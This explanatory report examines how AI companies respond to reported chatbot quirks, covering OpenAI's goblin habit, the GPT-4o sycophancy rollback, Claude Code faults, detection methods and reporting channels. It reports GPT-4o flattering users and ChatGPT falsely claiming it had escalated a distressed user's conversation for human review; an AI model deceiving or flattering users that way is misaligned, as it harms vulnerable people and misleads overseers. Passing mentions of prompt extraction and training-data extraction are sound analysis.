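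OpenAI's employees noticed this as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. When chief scientist Jakub Pachocki asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). OpenAI then added a line to the instructions that Codex gives the model, forbidding it to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (Willison, 2026).

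Anyone could read these instructions in a file that comes with Codex, and users found the line in late April. Slashdot noted that the same file contained no such rule for earlier models. Wired reported the discovery on Tuesday 28 April, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. People joked about a "goblin mode", and some suspected a publicity stunt. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reports that Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied that it was a stunt and partly confirmed that the model's habit of mentioning goblins was the reason for the line. OpenAI published its full explanation on 29 April.

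### What outsiders could confirm

The best independent evidence that the habit was real came from Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. Arena ran GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's instruction. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena confirmed the pattern and published a plot of how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words.

The same post describes an hour of tests that mostly produced no goblins. Its author gave five GPT models several short prompts, ten times each. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 named a giraffe every time. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced goblins in only two of 50 replies. The author took these results as evidence that the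 goblin habit was not a training artefact, but withdrew that conclusion when OpenAI published its explanation.

These tests were unlikely to find the habit. Most called for a one-word answer, which leaves no room for a metaphor. There were also too few trials, since ten attempts would usually miss a habit that appears in only 1% of replies. Arena could detect the pattern because it had so much traffic. One commenter, who had used the settings to ask GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, got goblins and tiny hats in every other reply, so a playful tone seems to have brought out the habit even without the Nerdy personality.

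Before OpenAI explained the cause, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few of the people who rate replies during training liked goblins, and that training had exaggerated their preference. He was right that a reward was involved. But OpenAI has not explained how the Nerdy signal's scores were produced, so it is unclear whether any human rater liked goblins.

Outsiders can therefore confirm that the habit existed, that it grew from one model to the next and that OpenAI tried to suppress it. They have to rely on OpenAI for the cause, because only OpenAI holds the relevant data: the scores, the training samples and the rates under each personality. Its description is believable, partly because it is specific and reflects badly on the company's own training, but it is incomplete. Researchers could use the scores for the paired replies to measure how strongly the reward favoured creatures,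 and dated training samples to see whether mentions of goblins began to increase when the Nerdy reward came into use or earlier.

### Was the repair superficial?

Some commenters called OpenAI's fix superficial and took it as a sign that the company poorly understood its own reinforcement learning. *The goblins are the paperclips* points out that the reward "leaked" out of the Nerdy setting and that Codex needed an instruction to keep the creatures out of its responses. The post compares the case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI with the narrow goal of making paperclips causes a catastrophe.

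The criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, because adding a line to the instructions doesn't change the model. The line also applied only to Codex, so people who used GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT or built their own products on it could still get goblins. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the line, for anyone who wanted the goblins back.

The criticism leaves out most of what OpenAI did for later models. The company removed the reward and filtered the examples, which both address the root cause but could not help a model already in training. It could have delayed GPT-5.5 to train it further, but that would have been excessive for a harmless metaphor and carried some risk of creating new habits.

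The critics have a stronger case about how OpenAI found the problem. The reward had been favouring creatures for some time, and no routine test caught it. OpenAI acknowledged that the habit, unlike most bugs, did not show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training measurement. A researcher noticed it by chance, and finding the cause took about four more months. OpenAI reported that the investigation produced new tools for auditing a model's behaviour, but it gave no results from using them on other habits.

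### Did later models keep the habit?

The models that followed show little sign of goblins, though no published count confirms this. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi, collects users' reactions to GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026. The comments on its writing are mostly favourable and don't mention goblins. One OpenAI employee joked that people were not talking enough about "goblinbench". The name suggests that somebody had measured the habit, but the post gives no score.

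Newer models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT in August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Many people who had been getting goblins in their answers would then have stopped using the affected model, whether or not the newer models were completely free of the habit.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It suggests that developers instruct the model to avoid stock expressions such as "delve", "genuinely" and "Bottom Line:". The list doesn't mention goblins or any other creatures, which is indirect evidence that goblins are no longer among the model's main verbal tics. The guide also shows that OpenAI still handles such habits partly by telling developers to forbid them.

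A proper check would give GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the newer models the same thousand playful questions, without any instruction about creatures, and count the creature words in their answers. It should also count words that nobody has complained about yet, because a test that looks only for goblins would miss a new habit.

### The update that flattered its users

A year before the goblin post-mortem, a training reward had given ChatGPT a more serious habit. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

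The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

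Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.5, while users' approval is worth 0.4 for the honest reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. Two separate changes each add 0.4 to the weight of users' approval:

| Changes made | Score of the honest reply | Score of the flattering reply |
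|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Either one | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Both | 1.12 | 1.22 |

Training still favours the honest reply when only one of the changes is made, but it favours flattery when both are made. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release, and most of the results were good. Standard evaluations showed no cause for alarm, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the user trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because one of its main measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped cause it, and a model that had learned to win approval would score well on that measure.

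Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody specifically identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company relied on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night as a quick fix and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Restoring it could remove the flattery because the flattery had arrived with a single update. The goblins lasted much longer, partly because they did less harm and partly because they had built up over several models.

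OpenAI explained the episode twice within a week. The first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the episode to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and did not describe the new reward signal or the testers' doubts. The second, published on 2 May, described both. Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

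In the first account, OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, while the second presents the reward signal based on that feedback as new. Both can be true if the company had previously used the feedback in some other way, but neither account explains how. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, welcomed the fuller explanation but thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

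In the first account, OpenAI promised to let users choose from several default personalities, partly as a remedy for ChatGPT's flattery. The Nerdy personality, which later became one of the choices, led ChatGPT to mention goblins often.

OpenAI also promised in May 2025 to let testers' impressions block a release, even when the numbers looked good. When its employees noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5, the company responded by adding an instruction but did not hold the model back. Flattery is harder to detect than goblins, which testers can easily notice and a program can count, because it has no single word to search for and users who enjoy it may never report it. OpenAI therefore needed a test for flattery, and it began adding one to its release process after the rollback.

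## What do companies do about a reported quirk, and does press attention matter?

How long a quirk lasts depends partly on which remedies the company has. OpenAI could undo the flattery update quickly, but it had no such remedy for the goblins.

A company can respond to a reported quirk by blocking the trigger, adding an instruction, limiting the product, rolling back an update or repairing the cause. Whether or not it makes a technical change, it can also explain the quirk, blame the user or stay silent.

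### Changes around the model

Engineers can quickly block a trigger by adding the phrase to a filter's list. As happened with the blocked names, the filter also stops harmless uses of the phrase and leaves the root cause in place.

Adding an instruction is almost as quick, because the company only has to edit the system prompt. It is less crude than a block, but the model may apply it too widely. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic told the models in Claude Code to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool uses. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing.

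After users complained about quality, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, which was already less wordy. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

An instruction in a system prompt also affects only the products that use that prompt. When Anthropic edits the system prompt for its website and apps, the change does not apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*.

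A company can limit the product to remove the conditions in which the quirk appears, for example by withdrawing a feature or shortening chats, as Microsoft did with Bing. It can do this within days, but every user loses something, including those who never saw the quirk.

A limit can also cause a new problem. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. Users soon found the program less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people didn't change it, and after five weeks the company raised the default again.

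### Rolling back and repairing

A rollback restores an earlier version of the model or its software. Its main advantage is that engineers don't need to understand the fault first. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing on 29 April 2025 that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying ones. A rollback removes any improvements in the update along with the cause of the fault. If the company hasn't identified that cause, the fault can return when a later update includes the same change.

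Repairing the cause of a quirk is usually the slowest response. Anthropic took 15 days in March and April 2026 to fix a plain software bug in Claude Code. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repeated itself because it had no record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews had missed the bug, and two unrelated changes inside the company made it hard to reproduce.

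A habit learned in training can take months to fix, because the company may have to change the rewards or examples and then train another model, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

### Explaining, blaming and saying nothing

Explaining a fault helps users identify which of their work it may have affected and gives outsiders something to check, though it doesn't fix the fault. A quick explanation may be incomplete. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes an OpenAI employee who attributed the flattery to a system message with "unintended behavior effects". In its full account a few days later, OpenAI mainly blamed the rewards used in training.

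A company can blame the user without investigating. This is sometimes fair, since people do write prompts to provoke a chatbot. But it leaves the cause in place and discourages honest users from reporting what they saw. Microsoft's statement about Copilot blamed users, though at least one of them denied trying to trick the chatbot.

A company can also blame its own staff. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on X. The company's side blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Even if rogue employees were responsible, that doesn't explain why one employee could change the instructions for everyone.

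Saying nothing takes a company no time, but users can't tell whether it fixed the problem, decided to do nothing or failed to notice it.

The table compares ten of the main cases. "None known" in the third column means that no public statement about the quirk has been found.

| Trigger | First public report | First company statement | Action | Cause disclosed? | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
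| Glitch tokens in ChatGPT | Early 2023 | None known | Probably a new tokenizer | No | Other tokens failed in GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| Long chats with Bing | February 2023 | A little over a week after the launch | Five-turn limit, later raised | In part: two possible causes | Copilot became hostile in 2024 |
| A plea to Copilot to avoid emojis | February 2024 | February 2024 | Stronger filters | No, blamed crafted prompts | None known |
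| Questions about a seahorse emoji | October 2024 | None known | None announced | No | Newer models failed in 2025 |
| The name "David Mayer" | 26 November 2024 | Early December 2024 | Unblocked the name | In part: a tool's mistake | Other names stayed blocked |
| Ordinary messages to GPT-4o (flattery) | Late April 2025 | By 29 April 2025 | New instruction, then rollback | Yes | None known |
| Programming tasks that Gemini could not finish | June 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Updates | No, called it a looping bug | Milder self-criticism in later tests |
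| Ordinary messages to Claude (serving faults) | Early August 2025 | Early September 2025 | Corrected or undid the changes | Yes | Different faults in spring 2026 |
| Playful chats with GPT-5.4 (goblins) | By March 2026 | Late April 2026 | Removed the reward, added an instruction | Yes | GPT-5.5 |
| Three dashes sent to Claude Opus 5 | 27 July 2026 | None known | Possibly a change to the website | No | Opus 4.8 still affected in August |

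The companies fully explained only three of the ten cases. In all three, they had started to remove the cause before they published the explanation, so they could present the fault as solved. Someone who reads only the published post-mortems will therefore get too favourable a picture of how these cases usually end.

### Does publicity get a quirk fixed?

The best evidence that press attention matters comes from the blocked names. ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again within a week of the first Reddit post. Brian Hood's name had been causing errors since 2023, with much less attention, and Jonathan Turley's still did in April 2025. The names apparently triggered the same filter and produced the same error, so the comparison is unusually clean.

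However, OpenAI called the "David Mayer" block a mistake and defended withholding information about some people on privacy grounds. If the other blocks were deliberate, the company had a reason to keep them despite complaints. The New York Times printed four of the other names and Ars Technica listed all five, so they had plenty of publicity too. OpenAI may have learned of its mistake from the coverage, but it evidently kept the remaining blocks after they were publicized.

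The goblin case is weak evidence that press attention leads companies to fix quirks, because OpenAI's staff noticed the habit first and the company had added its instruction before reporters wrote about it. Coverage may have affected the explanation more than the fix, since OpenAI published its post the day after Wired's story. But the post drew on months of investigation, and OpenAI may have planned to publish it anyway.

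The flattery case is similar. Several journalists had contacted Willison about the problem by the time OpenAI posted its first account. Willison thought the most notable thing about the account was that OpenAI
 had put it on its news site at all. OpenAI had already begun the rollback, so the press could have influenced how much the company told the public even if it didn't influence the repair.

Some quirks persisted even after they became famous. The seahorse emoji failure was one of the most widely shared of 2025, and OpenAI never announced a fix. Glitch tokens received press coverage in 2023, but new ones appeared in later models. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff saw the voice model miscount the letters in "seventeen", and it was still miscounting them in September.

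How hard a quirk is to fix explains these outcomes better than how much press it got. OpenAI could unblock a name by deleting a line from a list, and it could undo the flattery by restoring a model it already had. A general fix for glitch tokens or missing emojis requires retraining a model or building something new, for a problem that most users rarely meet.

Publicity can still help by producing better evidence. When users complained about Claude Code in March 2026, Anthropic could not at first reproduce the faults. It later thanked users who had sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples" online, and credited them with making the repairs possible. The claim is plausible, though a company has an obvious reason to thank its customers in an apology. A post seen by 100,000 people may reach someone who finds the exact input that triggers a fault every time, and engineers can use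 that input even without press coverage.

A researcher could use glitch tokens to test whether publicity makes companies fix quirks sooner. They would find 40 tokens that fail equally badly in one commercial model, report all of them privately to the company, and publicise a random half. If the company fixed the publicised ones sooner, publicity would be the likely reason. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

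### Quirks that leave no record

Any comparison of known cases has a selection problem, because outsiders never hear about most of the quirks that companies repair quietly. An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a company has 100 quirks, 20 of them publicised, and repairs half of each group, so that publicity makes no difference. Outsiders know about all the publicised ones. They also find 20 of the obscure quirks that last, but only two of those that the company repairs, since these disappear before many people meet them:

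| | Publicised | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| All quirks | 20 | 80 |
| Repaired | 10 | 40 |
| True repair rate | 50% | 50% |
| Repaired and known to outsiders | 10 | 2 |
| Unrepaired and known to outsiders | 10 | 20 |
| Repair rate that outsiders see | 50% | 9% |

To an outsider, publicity seems to make a repair more than five times as likely, although it has no effect at all.

The bias can also run the other way, because the longer a quirk lasts, the more chances it has to go viral. The seahorse quirk was almost a year old when it did. This would make publicised quirks seem slower to fix than others. Nobody outside the companies can tell which bias is larger, but a company could find out by comparing its own records of when each quirk was first reported internally, first covered in the press and repaired.

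### What system prompts reveal

Some quiet repairs leave a trace in the system prompt. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares a system prompt to a set of warning signs, each put up after somebody did something foolish. Many of the prompt's lines forbid things the model used to do.

*Comparing system prompts across Claude versions* (2025) follows these lines from one model to the next. The prompt for Claude 3.7 contained several short fixes, such as advice to count letters step by step. The prompt for Claude 4 had none of them, but the new model still counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly. The article concludes that Anthropic first adds an instruction to patch a problem, then trains the problem out of the next model.

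The "strawberry" question is weak evidence for this because it is so famous. But Anthropic described the same sequence in its 2026 report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had first edited its website's prompt to improve conversations about suicide and self-harm, and was now working on the same problems in the training of future models.

A new line in Claude 4's prompt told it never to begin a reply by praising the user's question. The line appeared about a month after OpenAI's trouble with flattery, which, according to the article, probably came too late for Anthropic to retrain the model. If Anthropic added the line in response, one company's public failure led another to check its own product. The only evidence for this is the timing and the wording, as Anthropic did not give its reason.

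Removing an instruction from a prompt doesn't prove that the company has repaired the model. In the prompt for Opus 4.6, Anthropic told Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, reports that Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, presumably because the new model no longer overused these words. In July, however, people who triggered the strange replies in Opus 5 noticed "genuinely" throughout them. By September, Anthropic had restored the ban in the prompt for Fable 5.1, as Willison (2026) found in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Either the improvement did not carry over to the later models or Anthropic had removed the line too early.

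Other lines fill gaps in a model's knowledge, and these are easier to interpret. The prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model might otherwise deny it. Opus 4.7 was trained on more recent text, so Anthropic removed the line. Willison (2026) quotes a similar notice in the prompt for Opus 5. This notice states that Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models in June 2026, which the model might otherwise deny.

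The record is far from complete. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the system prompts of its consumer chatbots. Even Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, and it uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. In September, Fable 5.1 described detailed rules for ending abusive conversations, and those rules were not in the published text. A fix could easily be in an unpublished part of the prompt.

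For ChatGPT, outsiders have to rely on leaks. Someone who specialises in extracting system prompts copied GPT-4o's before and after OpenAI first tried to stop the flattery. The earlier prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". Willison believes removing this phrase was part of the fix, but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

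Researchers have also found ways to detect changes in the models themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues do this using log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to its candidate tokens. For example, the log probability is about −0.69 for a token with a 50% probability and about −4.6 for one with 1%. Some companies return these numbers to developers along with the chosen token.

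The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the top candidates. The numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because a server processes the request alongside other people's. The researchers therefore average each candidate's log probability over many requests and compare two periods:

difference = average over all candidates of |mean before − mean after|

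If one candidate's mean moves by 0.2 and another's by 0.4, the difference is the average of those two movements, 0.3. For real services, the researchers reported a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods they tested.

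They used the method to watch 189 endpoints, each an address where a company offers one model to developers, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of the 37 affected open models. The original weights of an open model stay the same and anyone can download them, so those 34 were changes in how companies served the models.

OpenAI's endpoints had no detected changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate, there would have been about six, with a less than one in 300 chance of none. So OpenAI's dated model versions seem more stable than most. But this is weak evidence about ChatGPT, where the company can change the system prompt, the filters and the model behind the name.

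In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model without using log probabilities, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through one large marketplace returned them. They look for inputs where a model's two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, tiny rounding differences determine which one the model returns, so the reply varies. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

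An input that produces "yes" half the time and "no" half the time would give three identical replies by chance one time in four, so a single input is not enough to rule out chance. The probability that five such inputs would all do this is about one in 1,000. For most endpoints, the researchers used five inputs and sampled each three times. They counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

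Researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI, a company that hosts models, redirected requests for an older model from the French company Mistral to a different, newer model. The other seven remain unconfirmed, though two may have been similar swaps.

*You've Changed* (2025) uses a test that developers can run on text they already collect. It compares simple features of old and new replies, such as the number of words or the share of long words, and looks for the largest gap between the two sets. If 60% of the old replies but only 40% of the new ones have fewer than 100 words, the gap at that length is 20 percentage points. The test could reveal a new verbal habit that does not affect the first token.

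These methods can help narrow down why a quirk appeared or disappeared. If three dashes stopped producing stories on the same day that a monitor detected a change in Opus 5's API, a change to the model or its servers would be the likely reason. But none of the methods can show whether a change repaired a quirk, caused one or had nothing to do with it.

### How to check that a quirk is gone

The obvious test is to send the trigger again several times, but how much a run of normal replies proves depends on how often the quirk used to appear. If it appeared with probability *p*, the chance of *n* normal replies in a row with nothing repaired is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*:

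| How often the quirk used to appear | Chance of 30 normal replies if nothing has changed | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Practically zero | 3 |
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |

Thirty normal replies would be excellent evidence that something had changed if the strange replies had appeared about 70% of the time, as they did for one participant in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, but weak evidence if they had appeared 5% of the time.

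A partial repair is harder to detect than no repair. If a company reduced a quirk's rate from 70% to 7%, someone who sent the trigger 30 times would still have an 11% chance of getting only normal replies. Thirty normal replies out of 30 rule out only rates above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If 100,000 people sent the trigger each day, a quirk that survived at 1% would still affect 1,000 of them.

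A tester should also use the setup in which the quirk used to appear, and try several accounts if possible. Another participant got 30 or more normal replies on Anthropic's website, but the quirk still appeared through the API, so those replies were evidence only about one account and one set of hidden instructions.

A tester can also send the trigger to an older model that still has the quirk, as Opus 4.8 did in *What Claude Saw Below*. If both models reply normally, the tester may have copied the wrong kind of dash, or the company may have blocked the phrase for both.

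Close variants of the trigger need testing too, because a small change in wording can hide the problem. Austin's Nerdy Things found that one of Anthropic's filters blocked the reply every time when the message was "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of". The filter blocked none of 12 replies when the number was removed, and none of 12 when "Blacksmith" replaced "Cartographer".

Finally, the tester should repeat the check when the company releases a new model, because fixes can disappear between versions, as the ban on "genuinely" did. The check should also include some ordinary tasks, since a fix can do harm elsewhere, as Anthropic's limit on Claude Code's replies did.

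### Why are the statements so short?

Companies have some good reasons to say little about reported quirks. OpenAI's spokesperson told The New York Times that the company does not comment on individual cases. If it had removed a name after a privacy request, confirming the removal would reveal something about the person who asked. Privacy rules can also slow an investigation, as Willison noted about Anthropic's serving faults in 2025.

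Security is sometimes a reasonable excuse for withholding details. A precise description of a filter helps people get around it, and a published trigger may help them misuse the model. But the excuse is much weaker for a harmless habit like the goblins, or for a fault the company has already removed.

A company may also not know the cause yet. In September 2025, Anthropic added another model to the list of those affected in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, only ten minutes before announcing that it had found the causes. A detailed account a day before that announcement would probably have been wrong about which models had the problem. The full post-mortem followed five days after the announcement.

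A large number of complaints makes this uncertainty last longer. Suppose a company receives about 10,000 complaints on an average day, and the total varies by about 100 through chance. A quirk that adds 100 complaints a day will not stand out on any single day. Over 25 days, it adds 2,500, while chance variation in the total is only about 500, so the increase becomes obvious. Real daily totals vary more, because of news and new releases. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had at first struggled to distinguish reports of real faults from normal variation in feedback.

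These are better reasons for keeping a first statement short than for staying silent. A company can confirm that it has reproduced a quirk without naming a user, describing a filter or guessing at the cause. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four companies whether suspected changes to their models had happened, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Answering yes or no would not have revealed anything about any user.

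## Where can a user report a quirk, and must the company answer?

Some users report quirks in places that the team behind the chatbot doesn't monitor. One user described the seahorse loop on OpenAI's forum, in *Hallucinations and mind-blowing*, and the forum automatically closed the topic after 15 hours. Leaving it open might not have helped. According to an automated message reproduced in *Why is OpenAI Community quietly unlisting legitimate technical feedback?*, the forum is for developers who build on OpenAI's models, and the ChatGPT team doesn't monitor it.

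The quickest route is the thumbs-down button under a reply. In ChatGPT, it leads to a list of issues that includes "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI describes this option as a way to report content that may break its terms or the law, so it doesn't fit an error such as producing a unicorn in place of a seahorse. OpenAI also has a separate form for examples where its models "did not meet your expectations". That suits a quirk better, but OpenAI doesn't promise on the form to reply.

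Google also prefers the button because, as Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, it records details such as the model version, which engineers need to diagnose the behaviour. This is a good reason, since a screenshot omits those details. But a user who presses a button normally gets no case number or way to find out what happened next. Anthropic's usage policy, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, invites people to report "potentially inaccurate, biased or harmful" output by email or with the thumbs-down button. That wording covers many quirks.

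A support form at least gets a reply. In *How can I contact support?*, OpenAI asks for the steps that led to the problem, the time it happened and any request ID. A bot answers first and a person may join later, but the page gives no response time. In *Is AI support handled by real humans or AI?*, a user describes getting past the bot to report that the model forgot everything after one message. An employee agreed that the bug was real and asked for a recording. The user sent one, with detailed steps, and got an email saying in general terms that GPTs can't answer every question.

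Public issue trackers let other people confirm a report and add examples. Anthropic has one for Claude Code, but the major chatbots have no equivalent. Outsiders also run incident databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts submissions from anyone, and editors review them. It collects cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone, so most quirks don't qualify. Companies don't have to respond to entries.

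### What bug bounties leave out

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. These programmes have clear rules and sometimes large rewards, but they mostly exclude odd replies:

| Company | Where an odd reply should go | Would a bounty pay for it? | Promise of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thumbs-down button or feedback form | Only if it could directly harm users, case by case | None for feedback; aims to acknowledge security reports in three business days |
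| Anthropic | Thumbs-down button or email | No | None for odd replies; three business days for security reports |
| Google | Feedback button in the product | No | None for feedback |
| Microsoft | Researcher portal, marked "AI derived harm" | Typically not | Reviews every submission, but its bounty rules set no deadline |

xAI takes security reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, but it has made no known promise to answer complaints about Grok's replies.

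In a 2024 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI explained that it excluded problems with a model's behaviour because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. This is true of the goblins, but the block on "David Mayer" was a discrete bug with a quick fix, and so were some of the serving faults in Claude. A user who sees only the strange reply can't tell which kind of problem caused it.

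In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a second bounty for safety problems. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, and ways around account restrictions. Other flaws may earn a reward if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The bounty does not cover a chatbot that merely uses rude language.

Anthropic excludes hallucinations and other problems with a model's replies from its public bounty, but gives an email address for reporting safety problems with its models. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives a different address for much the same purpose. Anthropic also has a separate bounty for model safety, but participants must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

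ClawdBytes (2026) reports a researcher's claim that a report sent to the address in the bounty rules got no reply in 94 days, not even an automatic one. This is one person's account of one mailbox, so it is weak evidence about how Anthropic treats other reports. Anthropic's three-day promise is for security vulnerabilities, so the company can leave a report about a model's behaviour unanswered without breaking its written rules.

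Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, anyone who finds a flaw in the OpenAI model behind Copilot should report it to OpenAI. This makes sense for the companies, but the user must work out whether the fault is in the model or in Microsoft's software, which outsiders often can't do.

### The complaint that ChatGPT said it had passed on

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words over about three weeks. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Brooks had no history of mental illness and escaped the delusion with help from Google's Gemini.

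Brooks then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he doubted this, it claimed that his distress had set off an automatic warning and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it described the conversation as "marked for human review".

ChatGPT had made all of this up. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the full conversation with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) explains that ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the chat. OpenAI confirmed both points by email. Despite his four years at the company, Adler found ChatGPT so convincing that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability.

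The false promise, like other answers that chatbots give about themselves, was only a plausible continuation of the conversation. It was probably not the only such promise, because Adler mentions another distressed user who believed that ChatGPT was passing messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored. He objected and asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team. OpenAI replied with a general explanation of hallucinations and encouraged him to use the thumbs-down button. He sent more detail a third time, and OpenAI again did not engage with it.

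When Fortune asked about Adler's findings, a spokesperson said the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. According to Nolan, OpenAI had since improved its responses to people in distress by directing them to professional help, strengthening safeguards and encouraging breaks in long sessions. The published statement was more relevant than the answer Brooks had received, but it does not address the escalation ChatGPT invented or the replies from support.

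OpenAI's leaders had seen related warnings before Brooks wrote. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and others received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people describing extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The company therefore had ways to recognise the problem, but none led support to treat his report as serious.

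### How software security handles a report

Software companies and security researchers follow a routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, the company confirms it and prepares a fix, and the details become public once users are safe. A deadline keeps the company from delaying forever. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw.

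AI companies follow parts of this routine for security flaws. OpenAI (2025) asks finders to keep a flaw confidential until it has a fix or sufficient protection, and then agrees a publication date with them. Under its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI aimed to give permission to publish within 90 days. Anthropic asks finders to wait for written confirmation and sets no date. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company's attitude to publication is "we buy bugs, not silence", although it requires time for a repair before it pays a reward.

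Reporting a quirk privately and waiting before publishing can work when the quirk poses a security risk. After Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that endless repetition made ChatGPT reveal training data, they told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Secrecy has little benefit for a harmless quirk such as the goblins.

### Why quirks are hard to report

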